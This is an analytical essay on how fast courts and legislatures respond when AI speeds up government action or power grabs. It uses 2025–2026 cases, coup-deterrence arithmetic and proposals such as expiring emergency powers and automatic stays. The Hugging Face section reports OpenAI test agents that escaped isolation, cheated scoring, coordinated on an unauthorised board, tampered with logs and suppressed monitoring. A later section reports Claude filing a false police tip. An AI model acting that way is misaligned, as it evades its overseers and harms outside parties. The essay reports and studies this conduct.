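Since 2025, US officials have used chatbots to choose which grants and contracts to cancel, and courts and Congress have taken months to respond. AI agents at two companies have also broken rules, and the public didn't find out for days or months. None of these cases was a consolidation of power, and courts, reporters and voters could still act against everyone involved. But the dates of these cases help to separate the speed added by AI from delays with other causes.

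These cases cannot show whether institutions would stop a real seizure of power in time, because nobody involved was trying to get rid of those institutions. They probably also understate how long such action can stay hidden, as do the older secrets that reporters exposed.

| Case | Action | Public learned | Official response | Did AI supply the speed? | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities grants | April 2025 | At once, but not about ChatGPT | Interim ruling in July 2025, judgment on 7 May 2026 | Partly | Procedure |
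| Veterans Affairs contracts | From March 2025 | 6 June 2025 | Senators asked for an investigation | Partly | Detection and will |
| Ban on Anthropic | 27 February 2026 | Same day | Injunction on 26 March 2026 | No | Procedure, in a second court |
| Hugging Face break-in | 7–13 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | California sued on 16 November 2026 | Yes | Procedure |
| False police tip | July 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Police criticised the delay | No | Detection |

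### Choosing cuts with a chatbot

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and public programmes, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had used ChatGPT to pick out grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. Recipients learned of the cancellations by letter, but details of the ChatGPT review came out much later, through lawsuits.

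Three scholarly associations sued in May 2025, according to CBS News. In July a New York court found that the government had broken the law and should reinstate grants until after the trial. In August another judge ruled in favour of state humanities councils. By then the councils still had no federal money, and many had laid off staff and cancelled programmes, according to NPR's *Federal judge rules cuts to humanities grants were ‘unlawful’*.

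On 7 May 2026, thirteen months after the grants were cancelled, Judge Colleen McMahon permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations. She found that the endowment's founding law did not authorise them and that they violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). She also barred the government from giving the money to anyone else, according to a summary by the law firm Feldesman, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026).

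The government had argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any sorting of the grants by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to the Free Speech Center. If the government's argument had succeeded, officials could have escaped responsibility for almost any decision by asking a chatbot to make it.

ChatGPT probably saved DOGE a few weeks at most. A person who spent five minutes on each of 1,400 grant summaries would finish in about three working weeks, and a small team could finish in days. They would also have to read the grants they decided to keep. The court proceedings took far longer, as they did in the disputes over USAID.

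DOGE moved even faster at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides healthcare to former members of the armed forces. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the team on 17 March 2025 and the next day built a tool for choosing contracts to cancel, according to the AI Incident Database. He told it to mark as "munchable" anything that was not "directly supporting patient care", according to ProPublica. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

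The public did not know that AI had played a prominent part in choosing the contracts, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. ProPublica revealed the AI's role on 6 June, 80 days after Lavingia built the tool, in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, which MPR News (2025) also published. VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, but ProPublica could not establish how many the tool had selected.

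Two senators then asked the agency's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica reported. Democrats on the Senate committee that oversees the VA counted 655 cancelled contracts. Members of Congress had repeatedly asked for the information, but the agency's own lists left out dozens of contracts and contained significant errors, according to ProPublica.

AI let one engineer with no experience in government contracts or healthcare screen thousands of contracts, but some of the speed came from not checking the results. Anyone who opened a few contracts would have noticed the $34 million error. The response was slow mainly because the agency disclosed little.

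### How widely the government uses AI

Federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventories, over twice as many as the year before. Those inventories leave out most military and intelligence work. In December 2025 the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff.

A dispute in early 2026 gives a rough idea of how far AI had spread within the federal government. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, at least fourteen departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and NASA, took steps to comply. Anthropic was only one of the government's AI suppliers.

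None of these figures measures how much authority officials have given to AI. A program that summarises meetings and one that picks contracts to cancel each count as one use in an inventory. An agency that updates its inventory once a year could also easily miss a tool like Lavingia's. He built it in a day and left DOGE after about two months.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

One court responded within weeks in the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

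On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

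Agencies began to obey the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff received a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Within a week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models too.

The announcement took only two social media posts and no AI, and agencies could comply quickly because software is easy to block. A government that relied on AI agents could perhaps just as quickly replace a model that refused unlawful orders. But the president gave the Defense Department six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that replacement takes longer where people depend on a system for important work.

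Hegseth also bypassed a check in the law he cited, which requires the secretary to consult officials, determine in writing that no milder measure would work, and notify Congress before excluding a supplier. The memorandum justifying the designation is dated 2 March, three days after he announced it.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the ban and the designation on 26 March, 27 days after the announcement. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency pause of the injunction, and it complied for the next five months.

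On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic might have secret access to installed models, and argued only that it could not trust the company. The government would probably appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Anthropic has so far lost a parallel challenge to a second Defense Department designation, made under a different law. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend that designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

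The judges expedited the case and heard it on 19 May, but took another four months to rule for the government, by two votes to one, on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

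For now, Lin's judgment stops the wider ban, but the second designation still lets the department exclude Anthropic from some military work. The remaining delay is procedural, because a government that relies on several laws at once can keep part of what it wanted for months in one court even after losing quickly in another.

Anthropic's two restrictions were a weak check on the government. Lin found that the company could enforce them only through its contracts. It can't see the department's prompts, and once the department has installed a model, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down. If officials had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably have found out only through a leak.

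The department could also use other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the ban. Anthropic's chief executive dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly negotiated as "safety theater". This somewhat supports Hadshar's worry that AI suppliers would fail to act together against a president who wanted loyal military systems. But the department was asking for lawful uses, and suppliers might be much less willing to help with an obvious coup.

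### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI clearly accounted for the speed of a break-in in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in environments that it believed were isolated from the internet. The agents escaped and reached Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

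Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept their cheats. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked.

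The break-in shows how quickly AI agents can organise themselves, without the slow recruiting that human plotters need. But nobody ordered it, so it is not an example of a person using AI to gain power.

The agents left a great deal of evidence, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) needed only six days at OpenAI to study what the agents had done and why. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. Such an investigation depends on a company keeping records and letting outsiders see them, and these agents had tried to tamper with logs.

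OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, eight days after the period it investigated ended. Two days before the announcement, five AI agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed test settings and copied private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after the announcement. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, while some other plaintiffs want to halt AI development. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

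Four months is a fairly short time to prepare a complicated lawsuit, but a judge still has to decide it. Until then, the public depends largely on OpenAI's own staff and monitoring systems to prevent another attack. In his complaint, Bonta also points to a weakness in these safeguards. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

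### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites without permission. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

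The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", *Fortune* reported in October. A person could have filled in the same form within minutes, so AI did not make the action much faster.

The delay was in detection. The police had no easy way to know that the tip came from an AI model, let alone whose model it was. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the same difficulty with government AI agents. Anthropic had much better access to its model's activity, but it still took about two months to find and report an action that nobody had told the model to hide.

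## Can a slow check still deter a fast actor?

A check can deter a power grab even if it would take effect only afterward, because people anticipate the consequences. A general who fears prosecution may refuse an order today, even if the trial would be five years away. If most checks work this way, comparing how long a power grab takes with how long institutions take to respond misses most of what restrains people.

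In *Trump v. United States* (2024), which decided when prosecutors may charge a former president, the U.S. Supreme Court justices assumed that the threat of later prosecution deters presidents. The majority worried that it deters them too much, and that a president might give up a course that served the public, "apprehensive that criminal penalties may befall him upon his departure from office". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented, wanted presidents to feel that pressure. She cited philosophers and legal scholars to support deterrence but no measurements, and nobody can count the coups that fear of punishment has prevented.

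### When the threat stops working

Suppose someone has a probability *p* of seizing power. Success would bring a gain *G*, and failure would bring a penalty *L*. On average, the attempt is worthwhile if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

Someone who succeeds in seizing power can close the court or choose its judges, so they face a penalty only if they fail. By contrast, police can still arrest a bank robber after a successful robbery. If a power grab has a probability *p* of succeeding, the penalty has to be at least *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times the gain to deter it.

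| Chance of success | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

If AI raises a plotter's chance of success far enough, even a life sentence that is certain to follow failure will not deter them. At a 99% chance of success, the penalty for failure would have to be at least 99 times as bad as ruling the country is good, and no court can impose such a penalty.

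Delay matters much less than the chance of success in this calculation. Suppose a plotter gives a penalty 10% less weight for each year before it arrives. The penalty must then be about 37% heavier to deter equally well after a three-year wait, but nine times as heavy if the chance of success rises from 50% to 90%. A slow trial can therefore deter almost as well as a quick one if it is equally certain to happen. But defendants can use the time to win an election or obtain a pardon, and if that gives them an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty has to double.

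The threat of prosecution can also backfire. Suppose a leader's attempt to hold on to power has a 30% chance of success, with a gain of 100 for succeeding and a penalty of 60 for failing. The attempt has an expected value of 30 − 42 = −12, so the leader should leave office quietly, which is worth 0. But if the leader expects to lose 20 by leaving, because prosecutors are ready to bring older charges, the attempt becomes the better choice.

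Courts can also punish a successful plotter years later. In 1996 a South Korean court convicted Chun Doo-hwan, a former president, over the coup he had begun in 1979. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups warns that a future ruler might use AI to stay in power indefinitely, which would remove the risk of later punishment.

### Why subordinates matter

The people a plot's leader needs usually have less to gain than the leader does. Suppose a leader and an officer each lose 20 points if the plot fails, but if it succeeds the leader gains 100 and the officer only 5. An officer who refuses to help loses 10 if the plot succeeds anyway. The leader should try if the chance of success is above 17%, but the officer should join only if it is above 57%. Between those figures, fear of a later trial can keep the officer from joining, which can stop a leader whom that fear would not deter.

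Something like this may have happened in Brazil. After President Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, he talked to the heads of the armed forces about ways of staying in power. The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, told police he had warned Bolsonaro that this could lead to "legal responsibility", AP reported. The air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, also refused. He testified that Freire Gomes had said he would have to arrest Bolsonaro, and that the navy's commander had offered troops.

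According to DW's *Brazil military leaders told police Bolsonaro mulled a coup* (2024), Baptista said that Freire Gomes was key to stopping Bolsonaro and that a coup attempt might have taken place if the general had agreed. The Brazilian Report (2024) wrote that Baptista recalled Bolsonaro getting "scared" when he saw how little military support he had.

Both commanders were speaking to investigators and had reason to emphasise their resistance, and Bolsonaro denied attempting a coup. Fear of prosecution may not have been their main motive. Freire Gomes also said that the armed forces had no way to reverse the result, and Global Voices' *For the first time in its history Brazil sentences military officers* (2025) pointed out that Brazil had long granted amnesty for coups. Still, one officer's refusal seems to have mattered a great deal.

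AI agents have no career or freedom to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues note that human subordinates may face criminal charges under a later president, and see no reason to expect AI agents to have similar incentives by default. In the example above, replacing the officer with an obedient agent lowers the minimum chance of success needed for the plot to go ahead from 57% to 17%. The engineers who run the agents could still go to prison, but a leader would need far fewer engineers than soldiers. Developers could build law-following AI, which would refuse unlawful orders even without the threat of punishment.

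### Two prosecutions

Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and seven allies on 11 September 2025, 32 months after his supporters stormed government buildings in Brasília, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. By December the court had convicted 29 people over the plot, according to International IDEA's *Former President Jair Bolsonaro and allies are convicted for coup attempt* (2025), including the navy commander, Almir Garnier, who received 24 years. The two commanders who had refused to join the plot testified as witnesses. A Brazilian officer asked to join a future coup now has a much clearer reason to refuse.

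That reason is already weakening. In 2026 Brazil's Congress passed a law that could shorten the sentences of Bolsonaro and more than 450 people jailed after the riots, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026). The Supreme Court suspended the law, but by 6 December most of the justices had voted to uphold it, and voting was open until the 15th. Bolsonaro is serving his sentence at home and may run for president in 2030 if the authorities allow it, according to The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026).

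A quicker and milder penalty may have mattered as much as the prison term. In June 2023, six months after Bolsonaro left office, Brazil's electoral court barred him from running until 2030, so he could not stand in the October 2026 election and, if he won, use the presidency to try to end his own punishment. His son Flávio ran and lost to Lula in a runoff.

In the United States, prosecutors took almost as long to charge Donald Trump over the 2020 election as Brazil took to convict Bolsonaro. A grand jury indicted Trump on 1 August 2023, almost 31 months after the attack on the Capitol. The trial was due to begin in March 2024, but Trump's claim of immunity put it on hold. The Supreme Court ruled in July, seven months after the trial judge had rejected the claim, and sent the case back for more argument. The case had still not gone to trial when Trump won the election in November.

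The special counsel, Jack Smith, then asked the court to dismiss the case because the Justice Department does not prosecute sitting presidents. Judge Tanya Chutkan agreed on 25 November 2024. She left open the possibility of new charges after Trump leaves office, but ABC7 News' *Trump election case is tossed after special counsel requests dismissal* called a revival extremely unlikely. Smith wrote in his final report that the evidence would have been enough to convict Trump if he had not won the election (Fortune, 2025), but the case never went before a trial jury.

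Trump's return also helped the people who had acted on his behalf. On his first day back he granted clemency to roughly 1,500 people charged over the Capitol attack. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its charges against Dominic Pezzola, who had used a riot shield to break into the building (Rowe, 2026, *DOJ drops charges against Jan. 6 rioter Dominic Pezzola*). The last seditious conspiracy case, against members of the Oath Keepers militia, ended in August, according to *The Only Thing Left to Do About January 6 Is Remember* (Ford, 2026). Some of these defendants had already spent years in prison, so they were still punished. But supporters of a future plot might reasonably expect a pardon if their leader regains office.

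In July 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee asked the Justice Department to charge Smith himself over allegedly false testimony, according to Scripps News' *Rep. Jordan refers Jack Smith to DOJ for charges* (2026). Even without a charge, the request gives the next prosecutor a reason to hesitate.

The two countries differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. Brazil's Supreme Court tried Bolsonaro itself, which avoided a long appeals process through lower courts. But the most important difference was probably that Trump could still run for president. The Senate had acquitted him in 2021, and the US Supreme Court ruled in March 2024 that states could not keep him off the ballot. He regained control of the Justice Department before it could bring him to trial.

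### What the immunity ruling changed

The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled that former presidents have absolute immunity from criminal prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, such as granting pardons. They have at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and prosecutors can overcome that presumption only by showing that a prosecution would not intrude on the executive branch. They have no immunity for unofficial acts.

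Judges may not consider a president's motives when deciding which acts were official. The majority held that Trump was absolutely immune for his discussions with Justice Department officials, even though prosecutors alleged he had asked them to conduct sham investigations. It left the lower court to decide whether he was immune for the alleged scheme to submit false electors.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who organised a military coup to stay in power would now be immune. The majority called the dissenters' warnings "wholly disproportionate" to what it had decided. Jackson said only that such a president would have "a fair shot" at immunity, which seems more accurate, because the Court never settled how far the core powers extend. Uncertainty about prosecution weakens deterrence, and Jackson thought it highly unlikely that such "remote possibilities" would restrain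 a sitting president.

The ruling also slows future prosecutions, because courts must decide immunity claims before a trial can begin. An ambitious president now has a smaller penalty to fear and more time to escape it.

The immunity covers only presidents, so the officers and officials who carry out their orders can still go to prison. A president can pardon them, but only for federal crimes, and they have to trust that the pardon will come. The ruling therefore makes the caution of subordinates more important as a check, but AI agents could reduce how many subordinates a president needs.

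Courts can also still block a president's actions when the president cannot be prosecuted for them. *Trump v. United States* seems to leave intact the limits on presidential power from the 1952 steel case, according to *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026), an essay in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*. A judge could order a president to give back a seized steel mill even if no prosecutor could bring charges for seizing it.

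### What a late judgment can restore

A late judgment can restore what somebody lost if it still exists and whoever holds it obeys the court. This sometimes works even for control of the government. Malawi's Constitutional Court annulled the May 2019 presidential election nine months later, while the declared winner, Peter Mutharika, was in office. He lost the new election in June 2020 and stepped down.

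Suppose AI agents wrongly remove 200,000 people from the voter rolls a week before an election. A judge can put the names back a year later, but nobody can know how those people would have voted. The court could order a new election, as Malawi's did, or only declare the removals illegal. By then the winners might have changed the electoral law or appointed some of the judges.

When a court can't restore what people lost, it may be able to award them damages. But Americans generally cannot sue the federal government for damages unless Congress has allowed it, and since *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* in 1982 they cannot sue a president for damages over official acts. If the government does pay, the money comes from taxpayers, which does little to deter the president. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should create a new right to damages when the government uses AI to violate people's rights.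 That would help victims, but it would restrain officials only if the cost affected them or their agency's budget.

### Which slow checks keep their force

A slow check keeps most of its deterrent force against someone who couldn't abolish it even if their plan succeeded. A mayor or an agency head who uses AI to break the law still has to face courts they don't control. So does a company's chief executive, who can't issue pardons, at least until the company becomes powerful enough to defy the government. Elections also still restrain a party that expects to lose office one day and doesn't want its opponents to inherit the powers it has created.

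The threat of a later criminal trial can still deter a power grab while plotters need other people's help, especially if the plotters cannot pardon their helpers. A US president's pardon does not cover state crimes, so state prosecutors could still bring charges. Early disqualification from office, as in Brazil, makes a long prosecution harder to escape, though a government could also use it to remove an honest rival.

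Deterrence is weakest against a head of state who commands obedient AI agents and expects to win. Making the eventual sentence longer would hardly help, because the leader does not expect to serve it. Lowering the chance of success would help much more. If a quick court order or a few stubborn officials cut that chance from 90% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter the leader falls from nine times the gain to the same size as the gain.

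## Can legislatures and courts be made to act faster?

Legislatures can save a lot of time by deciding in advance what will happen if a president declares an emergency or an agency misses a deadline. Courts can save some time with automatic pauses and shorter timetables. These measures mainly speed up decisions. Most do little to help legislatures and courts detect a problem sooner, and a president who controls the agencies can still refuse to carry out what they decide.

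### The case for a strong executive

Some scholars think only the executive can keep up with a fast crisis. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, a 2009 paper by the law professors Posner and Vermeule, compared the American responses to the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. Congress gave the executive large new powers both times. Posner and Vermeule explained this with an idea from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who advised the last governments of the Weimar Republic and later joined the Nazi party. Schmitt thought that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis.

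According to Posner and Vermeule, legislators know little about a crisis before it comes and gain little by preparing for it. Once the crisis begins, they cannot manage it themselves and the public wants action, so they give the executive much of what it asks for. Courts get involved even later, if at all.

Every design discussed below has the same problem with preparation, because legislators have to adopt it before they need it. Hijackers and bank runs threatened the government from outside, but if the danger is a president who is escaping control, giving the president more power makes it worse. *The Executive Unbound*, a later book by Posner and Vermeule, argues that politics restrains presidents better than law does. Politics may not restrain a president who is using AI to influence elections or what voters learn.

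In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), the political scientist William Scheuerman questioned the executive's reputation for speed. A modern executive consists of many competing offices, and even dictatorships can take a long time over simple tasks. Deliberation got its reputation for slowness when legislators had to travel for days to meet and news took weeks to arrive. Scheuerman also warned that leaders who want more power can gain it by exaggerating or inventing a crisis.

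AI weakens his first argument, since a president could replace those competing offices with obedient AI agents. The second has held up well. South Korea's National Assembly voted down martial law in less than three hours. On the third, *The Economic State of Emergency* (Scheuerman, 2000) describes how governments extended wartime powers to strikes and then to ordinary economic management, until the powers became more or less permanent. Richard Nixon, for example, declared a national emergency in 1970 to end a postal strike.

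The best evidence against Posner and Vermeule comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. *The Bound Executive* (2021) surveyed more than a hundred countries in the pandemic's first few months and found that courts, legislatures and local governments had often restrained national leaders. Judges reviewed restrictions on rights and insisted on proper procedure. The article suggests that theories of the unrestrained executive rest on national security crises, which may be a special case. A president seizing power would probably claim to face a national security crisis, so the pandemic is only a partial guide.

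Davidson told Gultasli that concentrating authority in one trusted leader for the sake of speed would be "an extremely dangerous path".

### Emergency powers that run out

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed letting the executive act at once but making its emergency powers harder to renew each time. He was writing about terrorist attacks, and in particular the power to detain suspects without the usual evidence.

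| Period | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| First week, or up to two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | The executive alone |
| Next two or three months | A majority of the legislature |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

After six to eight months, just over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency. Ackerman expected presidents to act more moderately from the start, because they would soon need the opposition's votes. Legislators who had supported the emergency during the first panic could later vote against it without looking weak.

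South Africa's constitution contains a milder version of Ackerman's rule. An emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60%. In the United States, a president can renew an emergency every year and veto attempts by Congress to end it, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted to end his border emergency. Under Ackerman's rule, that emergency would have ended unless a majority voted to extend it, so Trump would have had nothing to veto.

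Rising vote thresholds matter because legislators tend to renew powers that need only a simple majority. In 2001, Congress gave parts of the Patriot Act an expiry date, then extended them several times. The last of them expired only in March 2020.

Ending a power that expires on a set date takes almost no time because no one has to make a new decision. But a leader could keep the power by controlling who votes on renewing it. In 1933, Hitler's Enabling Act won 83% of the votes cast, enough to meet even Ackerman's highest threshold. Many opponents were in prison or in hiding, and the Act's supporters made up only 69% of all elected deputies. The threshold therefore has to be a share of all elected members, including those the government has arrested.

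The rule can also end a state of emergency too soon. If a real threat lasts a year, 21% of the legislature can stop measures that most of the country wants. Ackerman also considered the objection that an official emergency procedure would tempt governments to declare more emergencies: "If you build it, they will come." In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, their 2004 reply to Ackerman, Tribe and Gudridge criticized what they called "talk of leaving the Constitution behind".

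Menon (2026) suggests a narrower approach for financial crises. Congress would define the facts that must exist before an agency can use an emergency power, limit what the agency may do, and require openness from the moment it acts. This would also help with detection, because officials would have to disclose their actions and a court could check whether the required facts existed.

Rozenshtein describes a scenario in which AI monitoring continues after a 48-hour cyberattack ends. Ackerman's rule would force a vote within two weeks. The law would also have to require officials to remove the system and delete the data it had collected, because otherwise the data would remain useful after the power to collect it had expired.

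### Automatic rules

An automatic rule sets a legal consequence in advance, to take effect on a set date or after a set event without a new decision. In 1984 Congress no longer trusted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate hazardous waste on time, so it wrote many such rules into the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments. The simplest banned putting liquid hazardous waste in landfills. According to the text on govinfo, the ban took effect six months after the law did, whatever the EPA had done by then.

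Other rules, called hammers, would take effect only if the EPA failed to act in time. The agency had between 24 and 66 months to decide which wastes companies could safely bury or otherwise dispose of on land. If it missed a deadline, the law would in most cases ban land disposal of that waste. A second hammer would have imposed requirements written by Congress on businesses that produced small amounts of waste, unless the EPA issued its own standards by 31 March 1986. The EPA issued them on 24 March.

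The hammers worked partly because they threatened companies, giving them a strong reason to want the EPA to finish its rules. Porter, the EPA official in charge of the programme, called the hammers "more draconian" than the agency's usual requirements (Porter 1986). If a missed deadline just leaves the existing rules in place, any company that likes those rules will try to delay new ones.

The deadlines had drawbacks. Porter counted 72 of them, 58 requiring action within two and a half years. He expected compliance to cost $20 billion a year by the 1990s, compared with $1 billion to $3 billion under the old programme, though much of this would be due to stricter standards rather than the deadlines. Deadlines also affect what an agency works on. State and regional officials later concluded that producing less waste should come first, but Congress had attached no hammer to that goal.

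In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, argues that Congress should use the same method for AI. She proposes a new safety agency with firm deadlines and default rules that apply automatically if the agency misses them. Under a separate plan from Senator Mark Kelly, government experts would have six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards each level requires. Congress could add a default rule to that deadline, such as a ban on companies releasing their most powerful models until the standards exist, and AI companies would then press the experts to finish.

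A hammer guarantees that a rule will exist by a certain date, but not that the rule will be good. An agency loyal to the president could avoid the default by publishing a weak standard the day before the deadline. Kornbluh points out that the Supreme Court now lets presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. She proposes putting more of the detail into the statute and letting citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce it. Those lawsuits would put part of the enforcement outside the president's control, but they would mean waiting for a court.

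### The war powers clock

The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Nixon's veto in 1973, sets a deadline for ending military operations that applies without a further vote. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. If Congress has not authorised the operation 60 days after the report is due, the president must end it, with up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

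Presidents have found ways round the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities that Congress has not authorised. In 1999 the United States bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, and Bill Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had authorised the campaign by paying for it. Members of Congress sued, but the courts held that they had no right to bring the case. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration continued air operations over Libya past the 60th day, arguing that they were too limited to count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger.

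The Trump administration made a similar argument in late 2025, when its strikes on alleged drug boats reached the 60-day mark. If an operation counts as hostilities only when American personnel are at risk, a president could fight with AI-controlled weapons for as long as the weapons lasted.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 let Congress order a withdrawal of troops by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling on a different law made such votes unenforceable. Congress must now pass a measure that the president can veto, and Trump vetoed two such measures in his first term, one on Yemen and one on Iran.

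The 60-day limit has probably had some influence. Without it, Congress and Ronald Reagan might not have negotiated an 18-month limit for US marines in Lebanon in 1983. But Posner and Vermeule concluded that the laws Congress passed after Watergate have mostly done little to constrain presidents in a crisis, because Congress loses interest in enforcing them. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that Congress gave up its power to declare emergencies mostly by marking off areas where presidents had usually acted first, such as sending troops abroad.

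The waste law worked better because it bound companies that courts could punish and set a date that nobody could dispute. The war powers limit depends on a word that the president's own lawyers interpret, and no court has enforced the limit. An automatic rule is more likely to work against a president if other people carry it out. Yoon's automatic suspension, for example, did not need his cooperation because the prime minister took over his powers.

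A spending deadline can work the same way, because US officials who spend money without congressional approval risk prosecution. But automatic rules help whoever prefers the default. In 2025, they helped the White House, which wanted foreign aid money to expire.

### Automatic stays and faster courts

An automatic stay pauses an action without a judge first having to decide that the pause is justified, as ordinary interim relief requires. Since 1984, a company that loses a federal contract has usually been able to stop the winner from starting work by promptly protesting to the GAO, Congress's auditor. The GAO notifies the agency within a day, and the agency must then suspend the contract until the GAO rules, for up to 100 days. The agency can override the stay if it explains in writing why the work is urgent or in the government's interest.

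The Reagan administration first told agencies to ignore this law, arguing that an office of Congress could not control how the executive carried out contracts. A federal court disagreed and a House committee threatened the attorney general's funding. The administration gave way in 1985, and agencies now routinely comply.

Congress could create a similar right for people affected by government AI agents. Suppose an agency used AI to cancel 1,400 grants in an afternoon. If any recipient who objected within ten days could keep their grant for another hundred days, the speed of the cancellations would matter much less. Unless the law also required advance notice, this right would not help with actions that take effect before anyone can object, such as a flight that leaves at night.

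The main drawback is that a stay would also delay lawful actions. In 2024 the GAO upheld about 16% of the protests it decided. If the same share of objections to an AI agency's decisions were justified, a stay would be worthwhile on average only if stopping an unlawful action did more than five times as much good as delaying a lawful one did harm. That seems likely for deportations and voter removals, and less likely for purchases of office supplies. Objectors might also file weak cases just to get the hundred-day delay, as companies that already hold a contract sometimes do.

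Where a stay would be too blunt, legislators can give judges a deadline. France has an emergency procedure for cases in which officials have seriously and plainly violated a fundamental freedom, and the judge is supposed to rule within 48 hours. In May 2020 the country's highest administrative court used it to order the Paris police to stop monitoring the Covid lockdown with drones, about two weeks after two associations sued. That December the court had to issue a second order telling the police to stop using drones at demonstrations.

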